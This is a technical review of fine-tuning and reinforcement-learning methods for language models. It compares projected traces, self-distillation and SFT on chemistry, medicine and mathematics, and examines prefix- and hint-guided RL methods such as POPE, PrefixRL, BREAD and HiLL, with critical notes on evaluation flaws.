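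The chemistry and medicine experiments compared projected traces with three alternatives: the original expert traces, one-pass rewrites made with the same prompt, and self-distillation from a copy of the model that sees the expert trace. The search for each SFT run covered three learning rates, three batch sizes and one or two epochs, with up to six epochs in medicine. The paper does not report the chosen settings, error bars or repeat runs.

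Each cell below gives accuracy on the new task, then the average over five tests of older skills, in per cent.

| Training | Qwen, chemistry | Olmo, chemistry | Qwen, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 / 60.3 | 32.8 / 60.1 | 35.3 / 60.3 |
| SFT, expert traces | 61.8 / 52.0 | 56.7 / 59.0 | 44.8 / 35.3 |
| SFT, one-pass rewrites | 61.3 / 55.8 | 56.3 / 60.4 | 45.7 / 51.2 |
| Self-distillation | 61.8 / 56.8 | 59.7 / 60.0 | 46.6 / 50.1 |
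| SFT, projected traces | 66.0 / 58.6 | 58.3 / 61.7 | 45.8 / 51.6 |

The published average for the Qwen model before fine-tuning is 59.7%, but its five scores average 60.3%. Fine-tuning on projected traces in chemistry therefore lowers its average on older skills by 1.7 points, not the published 1.1.

### Accuracy on the new task

Qwen's chemistry result is the best one for projection sampling. Its lead of 4.2 points over both SFT and self-distillation amounts to 25 of the 600 test questions. If we treat two such scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is

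$$\sqrt{\frac{0.660 \times 0.340}{600} + \frac{0.618 \times 0.382}{600}} \approx 0.028,$$

so the lead is about 1.5 standard errors. Two equally good methods would differ by at least this much about one time in eight.

The models answered the same questions, so the true standard error is probably smaller. It depends on how many questions only one of them answered correctly, which the published totals do not show. If the answers were independent, there would be about 277 such questions. The lead would reach two standard errors if there were fewer than about 155. The calculation also leaves out the randomness of training, which only repeat runs could measure.

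Self-distillation scored highest on the other two new tasks, by 1.4 points for Olmo and 0.8 points in medicine. Each lead is about eight questions, so these are effectively ties. In medicine, all four training methods scored within 1.8 points of one another.

The gains from resampling were also uneven. Compared with one-pass rewriting, it added 4.7 points in chemistry for Qwen, 2.0 for Olmo and 0.1 in medicine. In medicine, the first rewrite also provided most of the protection against forgetting, raising the average on older skills from 35.3% to 51.2%. Hundreds of further attempts per trace raised it only to 51.6%.

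An earlier paper, *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of how strong the chemistry baselines were. With the same Qwen model and questions from the same source, it reports 66.2% for SFT and 70.2% for self-distillation, averaged over three random seeds. These scores are not directly comparable with the 61.8% that Karan and colleagues report for both methods, because the earlier study used a different split, expert traces written by GPT-4o, and only multiple-choice questions. But self-distillation beat SFT by four points in the earlier study and tied with it in the later one, so projection sampling's 4.2-point lead could depend on how well each method suits a particular set-up. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication as of early December 2026.

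### What the models forgot

Results differ widely between tests, which the averages in the table don't show. Here are Qwen's scores on each test, in per cent. AMC consists of American competition problems, GSM8K of grade-school word problems, and GPQA of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

| Test | Before training | Chemistry, self-distillation | Chemistry, projected traces | Medicine, SFT | Medicine, self-distillation | Medicine, projected traces |
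|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.7 | 65.1 | 69.2 | 61.4 | 55.3 | 52.3 |
| GPQA | 25.3 | 22.2 | 30.3 | 21.2 | 24.7 | 29.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 34.9 | 37.4 | 19.3 | 33.7 | 31.3 |
| MATH500 | 73.4 | 71.6 | 67.0 | 38.4 | 62.5 | 61.2 |
| GSM8K | 91.8 | 90.1 | 89.1 | 36.4 | 74.2 | 83.3 |

In chemistry, most of the retention lead of projected traces over self-distillation comes from GPQA. But the model scored 25.3% on GPQA before fine-tuning, where guessing gives 25%, so it had almost no measurable ability there to lose. On the other four tests, the average falls from 69.0% before fine-tuning to 65.7% with projected traces and 65.4% with self-distillation. It falls to 58.9% with ordinary SFT, so projected traces keep their advantage over SFT even without GPQA.

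AMC is also a noisy measure. The published scores are consistent with a set of 83 problems, so the chemistry difference between 34.9% and 37.4% would be only two problems. On MATH500, self-distillation kept 4.6 points more than projected traces did.

The medical run is less favourable to projected traces. They had the best average of the trained models, but it was still 8.7 points below the starting model's. Their MMLU score fell from 68.7% to 52.3%, the worst of any method, while ordinary SFT kept 61.4%. Ordinary SFT lost far more than projected traces in mathematics, with GSM8K falling from 91.8% to 36.4%, so which method forgot least depends on the skill tested.

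Medical training does not always lower MMLU this much. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues also trained Qwen on medical questions from this source, and MMLU fell from 71.7% to 70.5% with SFT and to 71.5% with self-distillation. They trained for at most two epochs, while Karan and colleagues allowed up to six, which may explain part of the difference. How each group scored MMLU could also matter. If a grader extracts the answer letter from a written response, a model that has switched to writing medical-style paragraphs can score lower even if it knows as much as before.

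Training settings could also account for part of the benefit in chemistry. Joshi and colleagues' tuned SFT run on questions from this source gained slightly more than projected traces did, with about as little forgetting. The retention tests differed, so this doesn't show that ordinary SFT is better, but a better-tuned run on the original traces might have matched projected traces.

All five retention tests in chemistry and medicine measure knowledge or mathematics, so they can miss losses in other abilities. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* reports a wider set of tests. After SFT on chemistry, the model's MMLU score fell by 7.1 points, but its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 74.3% to 35.3%, and its score on the coding test HumanEval fell from 65.8% to 54.8%. With self-distillation, IFEval fell only to 66.8% and HumanEval rose to 68.9%. Projected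 traces might also protect these abilities, since they keep much of the model's usual way of answering, but Karan and colleagues did not test instruction following, coding or safety.

### Hard mathematics problems

The mathematics experiment adds two reinforcement learning baselines, GRPO and UFT. UFT is a variant that starts rollouts from part of the expert's solution. The scores are percentages.

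| Training of Qwen2.5-3B | MATH, levels 3–5 | AMC | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5 | 13.3 | 24.5 | 57.9 |
| SFT, expert traces | 24.3 | 10.0 | 16.8 | 45.5 |
| Self-distillation | 26.7 | 8.4 | 33.2 | 52.4 |
| GRPO | 45.7 | 24.9 | 31.3 | 80.8 |
| UFT | 47.0 | 29.3 | 29.7 | 74.6 |
| SFT, projected traces | 49.5 | 27.7 | 58.2 | 78.2 |
| The same, then GRPO | 54.5 | 24.1 | 65.2 | 83.0 |

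At face value, SFT on projected traces beat GRPO by 3.8 points and UFT by 2.5 on the hard problems. UFT beat projected traces on AMC, and GRPO beat them on GSM8K. The largest lead for projected traces was 26.9 points over GRPO on MATH500.

The MATH500 scores look odd, though. MATH500 contains problems from all five levels, so it should be easier than a test limited to levels 3 to 5. The models trained by self-distillation or on projected traces do score higher on it, but the untrained model and the SFT, GRPO and UFT models score lower. GRPO apparently gained 14 points on the level 3 to 5 test but only 7 on MATH500.

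The likely explanation is that the two groups of scores come from different evaluations. *UFT* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2025) reports results for Qwen2.5-3B on these four tests, and its scores for the untrained model, SFT, GRPO and UFT match all 16 corresponding figures above, to rounding. All 18 Qwen entries in its table have lower scores on MATH500 than on levels 3 to 5, whatever the training method, which suggests a problem with the prompt or with how the grader read answers on MATH500.

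Such problems can easily produce differences this large. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that dropping the prompt template immediately improved Qwen2.5 base models by about 60%. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), rewarding a small Qwen mathematics model for any answer the grader could read, right or wrong, raised its MATH500 score by about 29 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven well-known papers on reinforcement learning and found that most had understated the starting model's scores. In several cases, the trained model was worse than the starting model when evaluated properly.

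A more serious problem is that each baseline score averages models trained on different data. Liu and colleagues trained separate models on MATH, on an arithmetic game called Countdown and on logic puzzles, and their table reports the average of the three, which is 45.74% for GRPO. If the two puzzle-trained GRPO models averaged less than 43.9%, the MATH-trained model scored above 49.5% and beat projected traces. For UFT the corresponding threshold is 45.8%. Both thresholds are well above the untrained model's 31.5%, so it is quite possible that reinforcement learning on the same problems did better than projection sampling.

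The SFT baseline has the same flaw. Two of the three models behind its average had learned from solutions to puzzles, so the fall from 31.5% to 24.3% is weak evidence that learning from expert mathematics solutions makes a model worse at mathematics. The default settings in *UFT* also gave GRPO only four rollouts per problem, which makes groups with no correct answer more common.

Possible overlap between the training and test problems is another reason to discount the MATH500 gain. MATH's original training portion has 7,500 problems, so a pool of 9,254 must include some from the original test portion, the source of MATH500. Unless Karan and colleagues removed the overlap, the model may have been fine-tuned on some MATH500 problems. Qwen2.5 models may also have been trained on them before fine-tuning. When given the first 40% of one MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest word for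 word.

Self-distillation does not have the averaging problem, but it was a weak baseline here. It depends on the model's ability to learn from a solution in its prompt, and Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was too poor at this for self-distillation to match SFT in chemistry. Projection sampling also needs the model to use a solution in its prompt, but nearly all its mathematics traces ended with the right answer. It seems to require less of this ability, perhaps because following a given solution to its answer is easier than giving useful probabilities for a different attempt.

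The mathematics experiment does not include a comparison with one-pass rewriting. That comparison would have been especially useful here because the human solutions in MATH are often terse. In one published example, a two-sentence solution about inverse functions becomes a version that derives each value before combining them. In another, the projected trace explains why one should multiply by the conjugate before doing so. A single rewrite could supply much of this missing working, so the search that follows it may contribute little to the gain.

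The last row of the table shows that projected traces can prepare a model for reinforcement learning. GRPO raised the hard-problem score from 49.5% to 54.5%, a gain of about 51 questions, or 2.3 standard errors. The AMC score fell by 3.6 points, or about three problems. To show that projected traces are a better starting point than other text, the experiment would need GRPO runs starting from models fine-tuned on the original solutions or on one-pass rewrites.

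Training on mathematics caused little forgetting. The untrained model averaged 42.2% across chemistry, MMLU and GPQA, and the models trained with GRPO, UFT or projected traces all averaged within a point of that. Even SFT lost only 0.3 points on MMLU.

### Whether closeness to the model explains the gains

To test the mechanism, Karan and colleagues varied the number of sampling steps per block from 0 to 10 and trained Qwen on the resulting chemistry traces. With more steps, the estimated KL divergence from the base model kept falling and accuracy tended to rise, from 61.3% with no steps to 66.0% with ten. The divergence estimate is approximate because it uses the proposing model's token probabilities, which don't reflect the later acceptance or rejection of candidates. More steps could also have changed the length or clarity of the traces, which might help learning regardless of how close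 the traces are to the base model.

Swapping traces between models gives stronger evidence. When Qwen trained on traces that Olmo had produced by the same procedure, its chemistry accuracy was 57.3%, which is 8.7 points (about three standard errors) lower than when it trained on its own traces. Errors in the traces can hardly explain the gap, because Olmo's traces were correct almost as often as Qwen's. The fit between the traces and the model being trained therefore seems to matter. However, Olmo's traces may have been worse training material for any model. Training Olmo on Qwen's traces would have separated these explanations, because Olmo should do worse with Qwen's traces than with its own if fit matters.

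A mixture of half projected and half original traces gave 62.1%. This is between the scores for the two pure datasets, as the closeness explanation predicts, but only 0.3 points above ordinary SFT. If the benefit were proportional to the share of projected traces, the mixture should have reached about 63.9%, though this 1.8-point difference is well within the noise.

The medical traces show that the sampler can change content as well as style. In a question about a child with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels, the expert names the coronary arteries as the structure to check. The projected trace gives the same answer but adds two facts that the expert's answer doesn't include: aneurysms occur in up to 25% of untreated cases, and they can cause heart attacks or sudden death. The grading prompt permits additional correct facts, so a trace can count as "equivalent to the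 expert's trace" even when the model has added material from its own memory, and SFT then trains on that material too.

Training on text close to the model's own might teach it nothing new and only make it produce its existing good answers more often. In that case, the base model should catch up given many attempts. Karan and colleagues tested this with pass@k for Olmo in chemistry. The model trained on projected traces stayed ahead of the base model up to the largest $k$ they tried. It also scored well above the self-distilled model beyond $k = 2$, even though self-distillation had the higher single-answer score in the main comparison. On some test problems that the base model never solved, the trained model was right in up to 67.2% of its samples.

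Those individual problems are better evidence of new ability than the curves are. Many of the chemistry questions have four options, and random guessing gets at least one of 16 answers right 99% of the time, so a low score at large $k$ mostly means that a model keeps choosing the same wrong option. A success rate of 67.2% is too high for guessing, though in some cases the base model may have known the chemistry and failed to give its answer in the required form. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues found a similar gain from self-distillation, which kept its lead over both the base model and SFT up to $k = 128$.

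## How do partial solutions and hints guide the samples in reinforcement learning, and what do they gain?

In reinforcement learning, expert text can help a model reach correct answers that it would almost never find alone. The training prompt includes part of a solution, or a hint drawn from one, and the model writes the rest. Models trained this way usually solve more hard problems without help after training. Their advantage over plain reinforcement learning ranges from very large to almost nothing, partly because the plain method can also learn to solve some of the "hard" problems.

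### Why more exploration is not enough

Qu and colleagues tried three ways of simply making Qwen3-4B-Instruct's own attempts more varied, and none of them made more hard problems solvable.

One was an entropy bonus. The entropy of the next-token distribution, $-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$, is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens, so rewarding entropy encourages unusual choices. With the bonus, the share of hard problems with no success in eight rollouts stayed close to that of plain reinforcement learning, and the entropy grew out of control early in training and never recovered. The lack of improvement is perhaps unsurprising, since a solution can run to thousands of tokens and randomness at each one is more likely to break the reasoning than to supply a missing idea.

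Qu and colleagues also loosened GRPO's clipping, which limits how far one update can raise a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.01 gets no further push once it reaches 0.012. Rare successes contain many low-probability tokens, so a looser limit should let the model learn more from them. Instead, entropy rose again and no more problems became solvable. They explain that one large step takes probability away from the model's usual tokens without properly teaching it the rare trace, which leaves the model less certain overall.

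The remaining option was to optimise pass@k directly. For a problem with success rate $p$,

$$\nabla\,\text{pass@}k = k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p.$$

For $k = 8$, the factor in front of $\nabla p$ is nearly 8 when the success rate is close to zero, 0.66 at 0.3, and 0.013 at 0.6. The objective therefore moves effort from easy problems to hard ones. But if every rollout fails, the estimate of $\nabla p$ is zero, so the factor has no effect. In the experiments, larger values of $k$ lowered both the average reward and the number of problems solved. Qu and colleagues add that these objectives give some credit to incorrect rollouts to keep the attempts diverse, which weakens the signal from the few correct ones.

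### Ray interference

Another approach is to add easier problems to the training set, in the hope that skills learned on them carry over to hard ones. Qu and colleagues trained on 256 hard problems mixed with 256 that the base model solved about 30% of the time. The model improved faster on the hard problems at first, but levelled off below a model trained on the hard problems alone. When the easier problems were instead ones that the base model solved about 60% of the time, the trained model ended up solving even fewer hard ones.

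They attribute this to *ray interference*, a term from *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019). A reinforcement learning agent produces its own training data, so what it can already do determines what it learns next. When an agent uses the same parameters for several tasks, it may learn the tasks one after another, with long plateaus in between, even if learning them together would be faster.

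A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Let $g_e$ and $g_h$ be the gradients of the success rates on an easy and a hard problem, and let $\phi$ be the angle between them. A small step along $g_e + g_h$ changes the hard problem's success rate in proportion to

$$g_h \cdot (g_h + g_e) = |g_h|^2 + |g_h|\,|g_e|\cos\phi.$$

Suppose each success rate $p$ is a logistic function of the parameters, so its gradient's length is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This gives 0.21 for an easy problem at 30% and 0.0099 for a hard one at 1%. If the two gradients conflict only slightly, with $\cos\phi = -0.1$, the expression equals $0.000098 - 0.000208 = -0.00011$, and the model gets worse at the hard problem. Once the easy problem reaches 99%, its gradient has also shrunk to 0.0099, so the expression is positive and the model can start improving at the hard problem again. With a finite number of rollouts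 it may not, because its success rate on the hard problem may by then be so low that no rollout succeeds.

Qu and colleagues looked for the effect in a training set of two problems. When the model trained on the hard problem alone, it got no reward until a lucky success, then learned the problem quickly. Adding an easy problem on an unrelated subject slowed this down substantially. The paper gives conflicting accounts of adding a related easy problem. According to the text, it slightly sped up learning compared with training on the hard problem alone, but according to a figure caption, it caused a large slowdown. The only addition that clearly helped was a version of the hard problem with part of its solution included.

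### POPE: starting from part of a human solution

That addition is the basis of POPE, short for Privileged On-Policy Exploration. It has four steps:

1. Cut a human-written solution at evenly spaced points to get prefixes of different lengths.
2. Let the base model try to finish the problem from each prefix, and keep the shortest one that leads to at least one correct answer. If none does, use a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution.
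3. Put the problem and the chosen prefix in a prompt that tells the model to study the partial solution, work out which steps it already contains, and continue from where it stops.
4. Train with GRPO on equal numbers of guided and unguided versions of the problems, with eight rollouts for each.

The prefix stays the same throughout training. It is part of the prompt, so the model never learns to write it. This matters because, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, human solutions are correct but so concise that a model learns little from imitating them.

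With a short prefix, the model still has to write most of the solution itself, whereas a long one would mainly train it to finish solutions that others started. The unguided half of the training set lets the model practise without help, as it must in actual use. The model starts to earn rewards on these examples once what it learned with guidance begins to carry over.

### How much the guidance added

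Qu and colleagues chose hard problems on which Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times in a row. They measured progress on these problems without guidance, and on two recent competitions, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@16, in per cent.

| Training | Hard problems | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
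|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 / 7.4 | 48.1 / 77.3 | 29.1 / 53.0 |
| Plain RL | 13.6 / 32.9 | 49.6 / 81.4 | 31.0 / 63.8 |
| POPE | 15.5 / 42.5 | 53.1 / 82.6 | 37.8 / 67.5 |
| SFT on full solutions | 2.0 / 12.4 | 33.9 / 64.1 | 24.5 / 48.1 |
| SFT on prefixes with the model's own endings | 5.1 / 24.5 | 38.1 / 77.6 | 30.1 / 50.9 |
| Plain RL, 256 easy problems added | 8.2 / 23.8 | 57.2 / 82.5 | 37.2 / 62.8 |
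| POPE, 256 easy problems added | 14.3 / 38.9 | 58.8 / 83.9 | 38.1 / 67.2 |
| Plain RL, 1,000 easy problems added | 2.2 / 25.1 | 61.9 / 83.8 | 37.0 / 60.1 |
| POPE, 1,000 easy problems added | 14.0 / 36.4 | 62.0 / 84.3 | 40.5 / 70.4 |

On the hard problems alone, plain reinforcement learning raised pass@1 by 13.0 points, and guidance added another 1.9. Guidance had a larger effect on pass@16, adding 9.6 points over plain reinforcement learning, or about 25 of the 256 problems. Guidance therefore mainly increased the number of problems the model could sometimes solve.

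The base model's scores help explain why plain reinforcement learning did so well. A pass@1 of 0.57% is about one success in 175 attempts. On a problem with that success rate, the model would fail all 128 attempts in the selection test about half the time. A group of eight rollouts would have a 4.5% chance of including at least one success, and over 50 visits to the problem that chance would grow to about 90%. Many of these problems were therefore very hard for the model but still solvable.

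The case for guidance is stronger when the training set also contains easy problems, as most training sets do. With 1,000 of them, pass@1 on the hard problems was 2.2% without guidance and 14.0% with it. Ray interference may not explain the whole drop. If training sampled all problems equally, the hard ones received only a fifth of the rollouts, and so had fewer chances to be solved by luck. The unguided model's pass@16 was also still 25.1%, slightly higher than with 256 easy problems. It could still solve about as many of the hard problems within 16 attempts, but much less reliably.

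On AIME, the easy problems mattered far more than the guidance. Adding 1,000 of them raised the score of plain reinforcement learning from 49.6% to 61.9%, and guidance then changed it by 0.1 points. On HMMT, which is usually considered harder, guidance added 3.4 points to pass@1 and 10.3 to pass@16.

SFT on the complete human solutions solved few of the hard problems and made the model considerably worse at AIME. Qu and colleagues also ran SFT on the prefixes that POPE used, each followed by a correct ending from the base model. This worked better but still fell far short of plain reinforcement learning. These results may depend on the learning rate, as the SFT results in the forgetting experiments did. Reinforcement learning after SFT made hardly any more hard problems solvable than reinforcement learning alone.

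### PrefixRL: reusing the model's own rare successes

When no human solution is available, the model may have already produced a correct one itself, in an earlier training run or after hundreds of attempts. PrefixRL, the method in *Reuse your FLOPs*, takes its prefixes from these solutions. The experiments used 1,000 competition problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B, first trained to write long reasoning, had failed to solve in 512 attempts each. The researchers kept sampling from the model until they had one correct solution per problem.

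At a success rate of one in 1,000, this would take about a million attempts. But the traces come from the base model's projection onto the correct answers, so they are as close to the model as correct traces can be.

From each trace they made three prefixes, cutting at random points between 40% and 80% of its length. In the examples they examined, accuracy stayed near zero until the prefix included the key idea, such as a particular lemma, and then jumped. Training used the 3,000 prefixed problems together with the 1,000 originals. For a prefix of $h$ tokens, the update direction is

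$$\sum_i A_i \sum_{t > h} \nabla \log p(y_{i,t} \mid q, y_{i,<t}),$$

with all rollouts in the group sharing the same first $h$ tokens. Starting the inner sum after $h$ masks the gradient on the prefix, so training does not directly push the model to reproduce it. In this simple form, the mask actually makes no difference. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the terms for the shared prefix would cancel anyway. The mask matters once the loss also clips updates or averages over each rollout's length.

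Collecting the traces takes a lot of computation, so *Reuse your FLOPs* includes it in its comparisons. Even with that included, PrefixRL reached the same training reward with about half as much computation as the strongest alternative, SFT on the same traces followed by reinforcement learning. With equal computation, its final accuracy on the original problems, without prefixes, was about 45 percentage points higher for Llama and 30 points higher for Qwen3-4B. Increasing the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 64 did not let the alternatives catch up.

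The gains carried over to problems outside the training set. PrefixRL raised Llama's pass@1 from 38.2% to 61.3% on AIME 2025, and from 29.2% to 49.4% on HMMT 2025. On AIME, its lead widened to 18 points at pass@8 and 28 at pass@64, so the model had not simply become more consistent on problems it could already solve.

These margins are much larger than POPE's. The problems were probably harder for the model, since it had failed each one 512 times instead of 128, so plain reinforcement learning had fewer correct samples to learn from. PrefixRL also used more guided versions of each problem, and its prefixes were long by design. No experiment tests how much each of these differences contributed to the larger margins.

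Llama learned about as well from prefixes written by Qwen3-4B as from its own, and Qwen could also learn from Llama's. Although style matters a great deal in SFT, an unfamiliar style apparently does little harm in a prefix, since the model only reads it. The method's main limitation is that a model with no successes at all has no traces of its own to reuse, and using another model's traces offers a way around this.

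### Choosing the starting point during training

POPE and PrefixRL choose their prefixes before training starts. A prefix that is the right length for the base model may be longer than necessary a few hundred steps later, so other methods adjust the length during training.

*BREAD* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) searches for a suitable prefix of an expert's trace whenever the model fails. It first samples an ordinary group of eight rollouts. If all are wrong, it divides the trace into ten parts and has the model continue from the middle. If every continuation fails, it reveals more of the trace, and if every one succeeds, it reveals less. When a group has mixed results, it trains on that group.

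If a solution has $T$ steps and the model gets each one right with probability $\epsilon$, it solves the problem with probability $\epsilon^T$. If it starts with only $\tau$ steps left, the probability is $\epsilon^\tau$. For a ten-step solution and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the model succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts from the beginning and once in four with two steps left. Once it has mastered the last steps, training can start it earlier in the solution.

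They also prove a version of this for a student that moves one place left or right at random along a line and is rewarded only on reaching place $K$. The expert gets there in $T$ long jumps. The student cannot make such jumps, so SFT teaches it nothing. Reaching the goal unaided takes on the order of $K^2$ moves. If the student can practise from each of the expert's landing places in turn, starting with the last, it covers $T$ stretches of length $K/T$. Each stretch takes about $(K/T)^2$ moves, so the total is about $K^2/T$. For $K = 100$ and $T = 10$, that is roughly 1,000 moves instead of 10,000. The proof assumes the student can memorise each successful stretch and join them together, which a language model cannot be relied on to do.

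In the experiments, the advantage over SFT followed by GRPO depended heavily on the model and the data. The scores are percentages.

| Model and training problems | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO | BREAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 59.0 | 77.4 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 68.1 | 84.6 | 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, NuminaMath | 34.7 | 24.2 | 36.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NuminaMath | 47.5 | 53.7 | 64.7 |

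BREAD had a large lead over both alternatives only for the 3B model on NuminaMath, which has harder problems. There it reached the best alternative's final accuracy in a quarter of the training steps. Adding the complete expert trace to each GRPO group also beat plain GRPO but did not beat BREAD.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues then trained only on very hard problems and tested on others of the same kind. BREAD improved steadily, while GRPO and SFT made little or no progress. This is better evidence of a general skill than scores on the training problems would be, but the test had only 100 problems. The selection was also fairly lenient, because a fine-tuned model had to fail each problem only three times, which a model with a 20% success rate would do about half the time. A small model may be unable to solve some problems with any prefix, because it may not be able to follow the expert's argument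 at all.

AdaBack, from Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, spreads the search over the whole of training. For each problem it stores a range for the share of the solution to reveal, initially from 0 to 1, and draws a share $\rho$ at random from that range each time the problem comes up. If the average reward is below a threshold, $\rho$ becomes the lower end of the range. Otherwise $\rho$ becomes the upper end and the lower end returns to zero. With a threshold of 0.5, a problem might go as follows:

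| Visit | Range | Share revealed | Average reward | New range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0 to 0.6 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.4 |

AdaBack needs no extra rollouts, but it needs to visit each problem many times. In a very large training set, most problems come up too rarely for this, so it has to rely on an average over all problems.

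Amani and colleagues designed an artificial task to show that partial solutions can teach something other methods cannot. The model reads 16 bits, $x_1$ to $x_{16}$, and writes 16 pairs $(y_i, z_i)$. The model can choose each $y_i$ freely, but $z_i$ must equal $z_{i-1} \oplus y_i \oplus x_i$, where $\oplus$ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they agree. Random guessing gets every $z_i$ right once in 65,536 attempts, and 1,024 examples are too few for SFT to find the rule.

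Llama 3.2 1B learned the format from SFT, but reinforcement learning then made no progress. With AdaBack, the model learned the whole task in under 700 iterations. An older method, R3, cuts each solution at fixed points and trains on all the pieces together, without moving from easier to harder ones. With R3, the model reached a reward of only 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations.

The differences were smaller on ordinary mathematics. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy of the 1B Llama model, then the 3B model. R3 and AdaBack both started from base models without SFT.

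| Problems | SFT, then RL | R3, fixed cuts | AdaBack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 36.7 / 72.7 | 41.5 / 74.2 | 39.2 / 73.3 |
| MATH | 7.4 / 17.7 | 7.8 / 19.2 | 9.1 / 19.1 |
| DeepScaleR | 7.1 / 9.1 | 6.6 / 9.6 | 9.0 / 10.6 |

Adaptive lengths helped most on DeepScaleR, the hardest set, but fixed cuts did slightly better on GSM8K, where solutions divide neatly into lines. AdaBack didn't help when the model could already solve nearly all the training problems, as with Llama 3.2 3B-Instruct on MATH.

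Qu and colleagues argue that models trained to reason at length don't need adaptive prefixes, because such models often revisit earlier steps and so get practice from earlier starting points anyway. Their main results don't include a run with adaptive prefix lengths, so they support only the weaker claim that a fixed prefix can work.

A fixed prefix can also remove most of the groups with no gradient without improving accuracy to the same degree. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreachable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-3B to predict the next product a customer would buy, with each product written as a code of four tokens. Before reinforcement learning, they found the shortest prefix of the correct code, from zero to three tokens, from which the model completed the code at least once. Using these prefixes as hints reduced the share of groups with no gradient from 55% to 12%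 for art supplies and from 63% to 17% for musical instruments.

For instruments, the correct product was among the model's top 50 predictions 19.9% of the time after training with hints, compared with 16.8% after GRPO without them. But it was among the top five 10.1% of the time with hints, slightly less than the 10.3% without them. The full method also trains on the hinted tokens with a small SFT loss, so hints are not the only difference between the two models.

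### Hints instead of prefixes

A prefix commits the model to the expert's approach, at least at the start, whereas a hint can name an idea without dictating how the model uses it. *Scaf-GRPO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used DeepSeek-R1 to turn reference solutions into three kinds of hints. A knowledge hint names a concept or formula, a planning hint outlines a strategy, and a solution hint gives a concrete step of the calculation.

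Scaf-GRPO gives the model no hints for the first 15% of training, because many early failures come from problems such as an unfamiliar answer format and soon disappear. After that, if every rollout in a group fails, it tries hints from the most abstract to the most concrete, revealing each one a piece at a time, until the model produces a correct answer. That answer replaces one failed rollout in the original group, which restores the gradient.

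With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was 45.2% after GRPO, 46.6% after LUFFY and 50.9% after Scaf-GRPO. With Scaf-GRPO, the model needed hints for only 17.4% of samples, so training took about as long as with plain GRPO. Each part of Scaf-GRPO's design seemed to help. Accuracy fell to 48.4% when the model received only solution hints, to 48.0% without solution hints, and to 47.7% when it received each hint all at once. Giving hints from the start lowered accuracy by about 9% in relative terms.

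These differences depend on very few problems. The average weights each benchmark equally, and three of the seven have only 30 or 40 problems, with one answer per problem. The full method and the version with only solution hints differ by a total of 17.3 points across all seven benchmarks, and five problems on those three account for 15.0 of those points.

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) later compared several methods and found no gain from Scaf-GRPO. It took the scores for earlier methods from the paper that introduced SAGE, a rival method in which the model writes its own hints after seeing the reference solution. Each score averages 16 answers per problem, which makes it less noisy. Each cell gives the average for mathematics, then for two general benchmarks, in per cent.

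| Training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 / 22.5 | 37.8 / 46.7 |
| GRPO | 21.9 / 33.1 | 41.1 / 47.4 |
| LUFFY | 14.7 / 21.4 | 41.7 / 48.6 |
| Scaf-GRPO | 21.5 / 31.0 | 41.0 / 47.5 |
| SAGE | 23.9 / 34.0 | 42.3 / 48.6 |
| HiLL, rewarded only for mixed results | 23.7 / 34.5 | 42.7 / 49.2 |
| HiLL | 24.6 / 35.3 | 44.2 / 51.0 |

Xia and colleagues' method, HiLL, trains a second model to write the hints. When all eight rollouts fail, this model reads the question, one of the failed attempts and the reference solution, and writes four different hints. The first model then makes eight new attempts with each hint. The attempts made with the best hint replace the failed ones, and the hint writer learns from how well its four hints worked. As the first model improves and makes different mistakes, the hints can change too.

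A good hint should produce a mixture of successes and failures. It should also lead to solutions that the model could plausibly have written without it. HiLL measures this second property as *hint reliance*, which for a correct trace $y$, question $q$ and hint $h$ is

$$\rho = \log p(y \mid q, h) - \log p(y \mid q).$$

If $\hat p$ is the success rate with the hint, $G$ the number of rollouts and $\hat\rho$ the average reliance per token, the hint writer's reward is

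$$\left[1 - \hat p^{\,G} - (1-\hat p)^G\right] \exp\left(-\frac{\max(\hat\rho, 0)}{0.3}\right).$$

The first factor is the chance that a group contains both successes and failures. For a group of eight rollouts, this chance is 0.99 at a success rate of one half, 0.66 at one eighth, and zero if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. The second factor reduces the reward when the solutions depend heavily on the hint.

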